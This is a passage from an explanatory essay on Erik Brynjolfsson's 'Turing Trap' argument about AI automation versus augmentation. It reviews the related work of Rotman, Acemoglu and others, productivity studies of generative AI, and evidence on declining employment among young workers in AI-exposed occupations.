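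The comparison of 37% with 20% exaggerates the gap. Shareholders' gains often come from profits on which the company has already paid 21% in corporate tax, and the two taxes together take about 37%. Better evidence comes from the tax rates a manager faces when choosing between a worker and a machine. In a study that Brynjolfsson cites, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective rate was at least 25% on labour but only about 5% on equipment and software after the tax cuts of 2017.

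Brynjolfsson does not want to slow technology down. He would tax labour and capital equally, or even favour wages by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. He would have the government provide or subsidise training, because a firm that trains workers may lose them to a competitor. He also wants researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for AI systems that exceed what people could do alone.

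Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives, which he compares to a carbon tax, because he doubts officials could tell in advance which technologies will augment workers. But nobody can measure augmentation the way officials can measure carbon. Lower taxes on wages, for instance, would reward firms for employing people in any work, including work that makes poor use of their abilities.

### Rotman's article of April 2022

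That April, Rotman used Brynjolfsson's essay in *How to solve AI's inequality problem* to address slow growth and rising inequality together. The J-curve explains slow growth as a delay. Rotman's article suggests that firms had also been choosing the wrong uses for the technology, in which case waiting would not be enough.

Brynjolfsson told Rotman that many AI researchers saw their job as making a machine like a human, a goal he called "a lazy, low bar". In "The Turing Trap", he argues that matching people at ordinary tasks is often harder than building a machine that outdoes them at something new.

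Rotman also cited Acemoglu, who attributed 50% to 70% of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016 to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo blame "so-so technologies", which replace workers without raising productivity much. The self-checkout till is an example, since the customer does the cashier's work. If such technologies are common, they would help explain why weak growth and rising inequality occurred together. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, told Rotman she doubted that people would accept such large changes if only a few benefited.

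Rotman concluded that researchers and businesses had chosen this path and could choose a different one. In 2014 he had written that it made no sense to blame technology and that institutions needed to change. By 2022 he also wanted the people who design AI to change what they were building.

Rotman's article states one of the essay's claims more strongly than the essay does. Rotman writes that, according to the essay, the emphasis on automation over augmentation is the "single biggest explanation" for the rise of billionaires while average real wages fell for many Americans. In *Dædalus*, Brynjolfsson names "changes in technology deployment" as the biggest explanation, mentions global trade as another cause, and refers only to the wages of Americans with no more than a high school education. The version he released in January 2022 has the same wording about deployment, so Rotman was not quoting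 an earlier draft.

Rotman's paraphrase is understandable, because Brynjolfsson has just explained that how the gains are divided depends on whether firms use technology to automate or augment. But "deployment" is a broader term. It could include software that lets one company serve the whole world, which is how *The Second Machine Age* explained the highest incomes, or computers that make graduates more productive and do little for anyone else. Both can increase inequality without replacing any workers. Brynjolfsson cites research for the fall in wages but none for the claim about its main cause. Acemoglu's estimate supports Rotman's wording better than anything in the essay does, but it concerns pay gaps between groups of workers and is weak evidence about billionaires.

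The Economic Policy Institute, which had criticised *The Second Machine Age*, blames policy for weak wages. Its economists Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens argued in 2021 that governments had tolerated high unemployment, allowed unions to decline and opened trade on terms that suited employers. They attributed more than half of the gap between productivity and median pay since 1979 to these choices. They pointed out that machines replaced many workers in the decades after the Second World War, when pay kept up with productivity.

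Mishel and Bivens's figure and Acemoglu's can both be right, because they measure different gaps. Weak unions may also be one reason employers kept so much of the gain from automation. But if Mishel and Bivens's explanation is right, stronger unions and low unemployment would do more for wages than new goals for AI research.

### One automated task and many new workers

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), who study AI, made the main objection to the essay in *The Turing Transformation*. They doubt that automation and augmentation are separate paths. A machine that takes over one worker's task can augment many other workers, so what matters is whose task it takes over.

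Their best example is the London taxi. Since 1865 drivers have had to pass a test of the city's streets called the Knowledge, which most spend three or four years preparing for. Digital maps now provide that knowledge for free. Taxi drivers' wages fell as a result, as Brynjolfsson would predict, but anyone who could drive could now do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. That comparison overstates the effect, because many Uber drivers work only a few hours a week, and it does not include their earnings.

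Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also built a model in which a job combines a task that needs a rare skill with one that anyone can do. Output equals whichever of the two gets done less. For example, a hypothetical town has 100 skilled workers and 200 others. A skilled worker does both tasks and produces $500 a day, while the others earn $200 a day elsewhere. AI then takes over the skilled task, so every worker can spend the whole day on the easy one. Some output is lost because no one person handles the whole job, but each worker and the AI together still produce $600 a day. The AI costs $120 of that, leaving $480.

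| Situation | Daily pay of a skilled worker | Daily pay of another worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, if firms compete for skilled workers | $500 | $200 |
| After AI, if firms compete for all workers | $480 | $480 |
| After AI, if firms do not have to compete | $200 | $200 |

In the second row, skilled workers lose a little pay and everyone else's pay more than doubles. The economists call this a Turing Transformation. In the third row, skilled workers lose most of their pay and nobody else gains. The better result requires firms to compete for all 300 workers, and so to find buyers for 3.6 times as much output at the same price. If customers want only a little more, the price will fall or some workers will not find jobs. A taxi market could reach this limit quickly.

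The better result also depends on some part of the job remaining for people. Digital maps automated navigation but not driving. Waymo's driverless taxis automate driving too, so people who became drivers because of digital maps could lose their work.

Brynjolfsson came closest to answering the objection before it was made. In the *Dædalus* version of the essay, he added that most technologies involve both automation and augmentation and that the outcome depends on how people deploy them. He thanks Goldfarb, among others, for comments in that version, but not in the January one. In the Brookings conversation, he listed substitution as only one of six factors that decide whether a technology raises wages. Another is how much more customers buy when the price falls, which also decides how well workers do in the model. He still thought people could choose technologies that push wages up.

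Brynjolfsson's favourite example of augmentation shows how hard it is to separate assisting workers from replacing them. Cresta, a software company, gives call-centre workers advice during their conversations with customers. He told Korinek that the least experienced workers benefited most. But if the advice reproduces what the best workers know, their employer now owns that knowledge, which by the essay's theory of contracts can weaken those workers' bargaining power.

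### What machines can do now

Brynjolfsson spoke to Korinek four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and several of his assumptions about machines are now out of date. He said then that machines, unlike people, had a hard time with questions they had never heard before. AI models now routinely answer such questions. He also gave self-driving cars as an example of machines that needed human help in rare situations.

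In the essay, he wrote that AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist but was not very good at the job's other 26 tasks, such as comforting a patient or coordinating a care plan. In the blunter January version, he wrote that AI "cannot do" them. Language models can now draft care plans and do well at written reassurance, though a frightened patient in a clinic may still want a person. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to patients' questions from an online forum, and the health professionals rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic.

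Brynjolfsson also relied on his earlier study of 950 occupations, which found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study assessed machine learning as it was in 2018. Researchers now test AI on complex, multi-step professional work (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval, its own test of 1,320 tasks, and models have improved since. These tasks come with clear instructions, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. The results therefore do not show that AI can take over whole occupations, but the 2018 study is no longer good evidence that it can't.

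His physical examples have held up better. Machines cannot comfort a baby, and picking ripe soft fruit is still difficult for robots. But navigating a forest was a poor example even in 2022, because researchers in Zurich had already flown a drone through one at up to 40 kilometres an hour.

The essay's warning holds even without these limits. If machines are better substitutes for people than Brynjolfsson expected, workers have less bargaining power and the trap is closer. His reassurance depends on the limits much more. He argued that copying people was harder and less rewarding than building machines with different strengths, so firms would often do better by keeping people involved. But language models first learn by imitating human writing, an approach that has produced some of the most capable and widely useful AI so far.

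### Joint tests and pro-worker AI

Brynjolfsson has since made his proposal for new benchmarks more specific. In 2025 he and Andreas Haupt, also at Stanford, recommended "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and researchers score the joint result. Spence (2025) explained in *Can AI Deliver Broad-Based Prosperity?* that they made this recommendation because many existing benchmarks favour automation and few include people, so developers who compete for high scores have little reason to make AI that works well with a person.

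Such tests cost more because researchers have to recruit people, and the results depend on their skill. They also need a comparison with the AI working alone. If the pair does no better, the employer could do without the person. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions. A benchmark might encourage developers to improve on these results, but it can't guarantee that people will have something to add.

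Spence points out that even successful augmentation can reduce employment in an industry if demand grows too little when prices fall. He would combine joint tests with public funding for AI that assists people and investment in infrastructure to create jobs during the transition.

Acemoglu, Autor and fellow MIT economist Simon Johnson developed a related idea in a 2026 paper on "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The clearest case is technology that creates new tasks for people. They are more cautious about tools that let beginners do experts' work, because these can make that expertise worth less. This explains the London taxi example better than Brynjolfsson's two categories do, because digital maps helped new drivers but also destroyed the value of the Knowledge.

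Acemoglu (2026) took the case to a wider audience that July in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, arguing that AI could avoid repeating the rise in inequality of the past 40 years only if societies redirected it. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* leaves much of that redirection to the leaders who design and deploy AI, but Brynjolfsson's account of their incentives gives reason to doubt that they will do it unprompted.

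Gabriel Unger, who works at the lab that Brynjolfsson directs, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the case again in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026). They accept that automation is sometimes good, but they think AI research devotes too much effort to it, partly because of the culture of computer science. They also call some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds, and link to *The Turing Trap* in support. *The Turing Trap* is still a useful source for the economic grounds, but a weak one for the technical grounds because its examples come from before ChatGPT.

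## Brynjolfsson's optimism about generative AI

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, giving the public easy access to generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Brynjolfsson was enthusiastic, even though a machine that imitates human writing might have seemed to him an example of the Turing Trap. At Davos in January 2023 he said the hype was "legit", according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Will Be the Calculator for Writing, Top Economist Says*, and he expected ChatGPT to help people write much as calculators had helped them do arithmetic. By May he was saying he would have to revise an earlier paper on machine learning and the workforce "dramatically", as Slashdot reported.

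Brynjolfsson was optimistic partly because generative AI was easy to adopt. Firms had needed decades to rebuild factories around electric motors, but anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT in plain English. The technology also seemed to help the weakest workers most, based on the first experiments. Earlier computers had mostly raised the pay of educated workers, which was a large part of the "spread" he and McAfee had worried about.

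### Rotman's article of March 2023

Rotman's *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy* described a gold rush in which companies could see how to make money from the technology, while its likely effect on workers was "far less obvious". Brynjolfsson told him that generative AI could add trillions of dollars to US economic growth within a decade, because most of the economy is knowledge and information work. He also considered ChatGPT a prime example of what he had warned about in "The Turing Trap". His optimism depended on companies using it to do new things rather than simply to replace people.

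Rotman's main evidence was an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then doctoral students at MIT. They paid several hundred college-educated professionals to write short documents of the kind their jobs required, such as press releases and delicate emails, and gave half of them ChatGPT. In the version published in *Science* that July, those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators who did not know who had used it graded their work 18% higher. People who had done poorly on a first task without ChatGPT improved most, so the gap between weak and strong writers narrowed.

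The tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes and required no knowledge of a particular company or customer, so the gain in ordinary office work could be smaller. The experiment also could not show whether employers would respond to the time saved by asking for more writing or by employing fewer writers.

Rotman built his argument on that choice. He thought generative AI might help less skilled workers do better-paid work, or companies might use it to eliminate creative and analytical jobs that had seemed safe from automation. Coyle, the Cambridge economist he had interviewed a year earlier, worried that the companies already dominating the digital economy would control the new models too. Rotman concluded, in the words of his full headline, that "we need to decide what that looks like."

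### Novices in a call centre

A month later Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond released *Generative AI at Work*, a study of real employees over months. A large software company had given its customer-support agents an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The assistant reads a typed conversation with a customer and suggests replies, which the agent can use, edit or ignore. Its developers trained it on past conversations so it would learn what the company's best agents did differently.

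The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Suppose agents who receive it go from resolving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.4, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.1 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between these gains, 0.3 problems an hour. Subtracting the second gain removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a product update that made customers' questions easier. The estimate would be too high if managers had first chosen agents who were about to improve anyway.

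In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, the economists used data on 5,172 agents and found that the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average, compared with 14% in the draft. Inexperienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) cite gains of over 30% for the least experienced agents and add that customers were happier and fewer agents left.

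None of this gives a figure for the whole economy. Economists usually estimate one from a single industry's gain using Hulten's theorem, which holds that in competitive markets the total gain equals the industry's gain multiplied by its share of the economy. If support agents earned 1% of all wages, a 15% gain among them would raise national productivity by 0.15%.

The 15% figure could be too high or too low for other work today. Typed customer support suits AI unusually well, because the same problems keep coming back and the company has thousands of records of good answers. The figure also leaves out the cost of the assistant, since it measures only problems resolved per hour. But the company was using technology from 2020, and current models can do far more.

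### "Machines of Mind"

Martin Baily, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote "Machines of Mind" with Brynjolfsson and Korinek in May 2023. They distinguish two ways AI could make a country richer.

The first is a one-time gain in efficiency. If generative AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive over a decade or two, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, Hulten's theorem gives a total gain of 18%. Once firms finish adopting the technology, growth returns to its old rate.

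The second is faster innovation. Scientists and managers also do cognitive work, and their discoveries and reorganisations drive productivity growth. Baily and colleagues suppose that productivity grows by 2% a year and that AI makes the people behind that growth 20% more productive, which would raise growth to 2.4%. Nobody would notice the difference in a single year, but it compounds, and after ten years the economy would be about 4% larger than otherwise (the essay gives 5%, which is a little too high).

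The essay's diagram shows output nearly doubling in 20 years. The following calculation, which starts from the essay's baseline of 1.5% growth a year, shows that this result depends heavily on a bigger boost to innovation than the one in the example.

| Assumption | Productivity after 20 years (today = 100) |
|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 135 |
| One-time gain of 18% | 159 |
| One-time gain, and growth 20% faster (1.8% a year) | 169 |
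| One-time gain, and growth one percentage point faster (2.5% a year), as in the diagram | 193 |

By the essay's reasoning, AI would have to make innovators about 67% more productive to raise growth from 1.5% to 2.5%. It may be reasonable to expect that from today's models, which already do a growing share of AI research, but the essay offers no evidence for it.

Baily and colleagues' claim that more productive innovators would raise the growth rate "in perpetuity" is harder to defend, because it assumes that finding new ideas does not become more difficult. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that it does, and estimated that the research effort needed to keep the US economy growing at a constant rate doubles about every 13 years. If that continues, a single improvement in researchers' productivity speeds up growth only temporarily, and sustaining the higher rate would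 require AI that keeps getting better at research.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate a one-time gain nearly thirty times Acemoglu's 0.6%, although both forecasts use Hulten's theorem and take their cost savings from the same two experiments, Noy and Zhang's and the call-centre study. The forecasts differ mostly because Acemoglu's covers 4.6% of the economy's work and theirs covers all cognitive work, or 60%. To reach their figure, nearly every office, hospital and law firm would have to use the technology well, and they admit that the J-curve could delay this.

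They were less confident about who would benefit, and warned that many workers, including some in the best-paid occupations, could face lower wages. They also argued that counting lost jobs was the wrong way to measure the harm, because most people who lose a job have to find another, so the harm appears in their pay.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In August 2025 Brynjolfsson's own lab reported job losses, but only among one group of workers. He, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, which pays more than 26 million American workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and tracked employment by age in each group.

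*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) first reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, then 16% in its November version. Both figures allowed for changes that affected a whole firm. The August 2026 revision gives 19%, but by a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). By this measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in eleven months, not the 6 points found by subtracting the original 13% from 19%.

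Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment in their sample grew by 6% overall and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total. Firms were hiring fewer young workers, not dismissing them more often.

Software development and customer service are two of the affected occupations, which seems to conflict with the call-centre study, where AI helped beginners most. But if each beginner can handle more customers and the number of customers stays the same, a company needs fewer beginners, so AI can help those who have the job while hurting those looking for one.

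The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users ask its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Among the youngest workers, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly asked Claude to do tasks for them, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. In occupations where people mainly asked Claude for help, employment of workers over 40 grew somewhat faster. This fits the distinction between automation and augmentation in "The Turing Trap". Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks, more easily than the tacit knowledge they get from experience.

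### Interest rates, remote work and education

Critics have proposed other causes. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may make it harder to train beginners, and school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared. The economist Luis Garicano told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that there was a lot of discussion about whether covid explained the pattern.

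In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that existing evidence did not make interest rates a good explanation. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, where AI can do little of the work. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that if you remove the technology industry or divide the data in other ways, "you still get this effect". The August revision supports him on technology firms and interest rates, but education is an important exception. The table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth.

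| What the comparison allows for | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, a range that now includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that education may be part of how AI does harm, because college teaches the codified knowledge that AI can reproduce. If so, adjusting for education removes some of the effect they want to measure. But if graduates' jobs were in trouble for another reason, the smaller estimate is better. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

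Timing is also a problem, because exposed occupations had been losing ground since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, after doing unusually well early in the pandemic. Their relative position fell about 30 points from its peak. The first 13 points only reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 came after November 2022 and took it well below its 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal would have stopped at that level, so something else was pushing it down, and AI is a plausible candidate.

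The biggest doubt is whether ADP's clients are typical. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. The ADP sample contains few small firms. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed, although including them made little difference. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also acknowledge that after improvements to the data, the estimates that allow for firm-wide changes in hiring, which were behind the 13% and 16% headlines, depend more on how they set up the analysis.

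There is therefore strong evidence that entry-level hiring declined at the firms in the sample, but much weaker evidence that AI caused most of the decline. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues now call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

### Rotman on the "AI jobs hysteria"

In December 2025 Rotman and the *Financial Times* columnist Richard Waters discussed AI and the job market in *The State of AI* (Waters and Rotman, 2025), a joint series by their two publications. Rotman wrote about the subject at greater length the following May in MIT Technology Review's *A reality check on the AI jobs hysteria* (2026). He wrote that the "short answer" to whether AI had begun to devour white-collar work was "No."

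Rotman reported that unemployment was lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the others, and that there was no sign of large numbers of people moving from exposed jobs into manual ones. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told him that only one in five companies used AI for any business function. That figure may understate how far AI has spread, since Rotman also cites surveys by the Harvard economist David Deming in which a little over 40% of workers used it, many of them evidently before their employers did.

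Rotman took "Canaries" seriously but thought the occupations it concerned were "just a sliver" of the labour market. He wrote that, after allowing for other factors, the researchers saw "convincing evidence" that AI had a significant effect starting in 2024. That is stronger than the researchers' own wording three months later. Elsewhere in the article, he was more careful, saying it was uncertain how much of young people's trouble was due to AI. He also cited economists at the Federal Reserve Board who found that employment of coders was still growing, though more slowly than before ChatGPT.

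Rotman also looked back at his own 2013 article, which he described as part of a popular theme at a time when jobs were scarce. He listed it with two forecasts from 2016: a White House warning that automated vehicles could eliminate between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Rotman wrote that none of these predictions came true, and that there are now more radiologists than ever. He acknowledged that this time could be different, but wanted to focus less on dystopian fears and more on the difficult transitions that millions of workers would probably face.

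Rotman wrote that it was hard to find an economist more enthusiastic about AI's future than Brynjolfsson, who told him that "perhaps the best productivity growth of my lifetime is coming up." Brynjolfsson also complained that the country was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and less than 1% of that on understanding its effects. Rotman agreed that more data was needed. In 2013 he had relied on two national charts to introduce Brynjolfsson's case, but by 2026 he wrote that existing data could not adequately explain how AI was affecting jobs.

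### The forecast of August 2026

That August, Brynjolfsson told *The Washington Post* that an AI "job apocalypse" was unlikely. In the interview, which Slashdot quotes at length, he predicted much more capable AI by 2030, meaningfully faster productivity growth, and an unemployment rate "somewhere in its historical range". He expected demand for senior programmers to stay high even as AI took over routine coding.

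The unemployment forecast is easy to meet. The US rate has ranged from 2.5% to 14.8% since 1948, so even a severe recession would fall within the range. A normal rate also would not show that workers were doing well. "Machines of Mind" argues that people who lose work to AI will mostly find other jobs, perhaps at lower pay. "Canaries" shows the opposite so far, with fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI and little difference in base pay. However, wages may be slow to adjust, and the data leave out bonuses and shares.

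Newer evidence mostly supports him on the absence of mass unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. New graduates' unemployment did not jump from earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when the count included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. In September *The Economist* went further and argued that AI's first effects on employment looked positive, according to Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026).

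However, unemployment among new graduates had already risen 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Fairlie and Wu's result is also compatible with "Canaries", because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. The household survey has too few young people in each occupation to show such moves reliably.

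Brynjolfsson takes the loss of entry-level jobs seriously. He told the *Post* that companies were "closing the on-ramp" for people starting their careers, and would later lack the experienced staff they needed. He wants firms to use AI to train beginners faster, as one company he mentioned already does. The call-centre study suggests this can work, since agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with six months' experience who worked without it.
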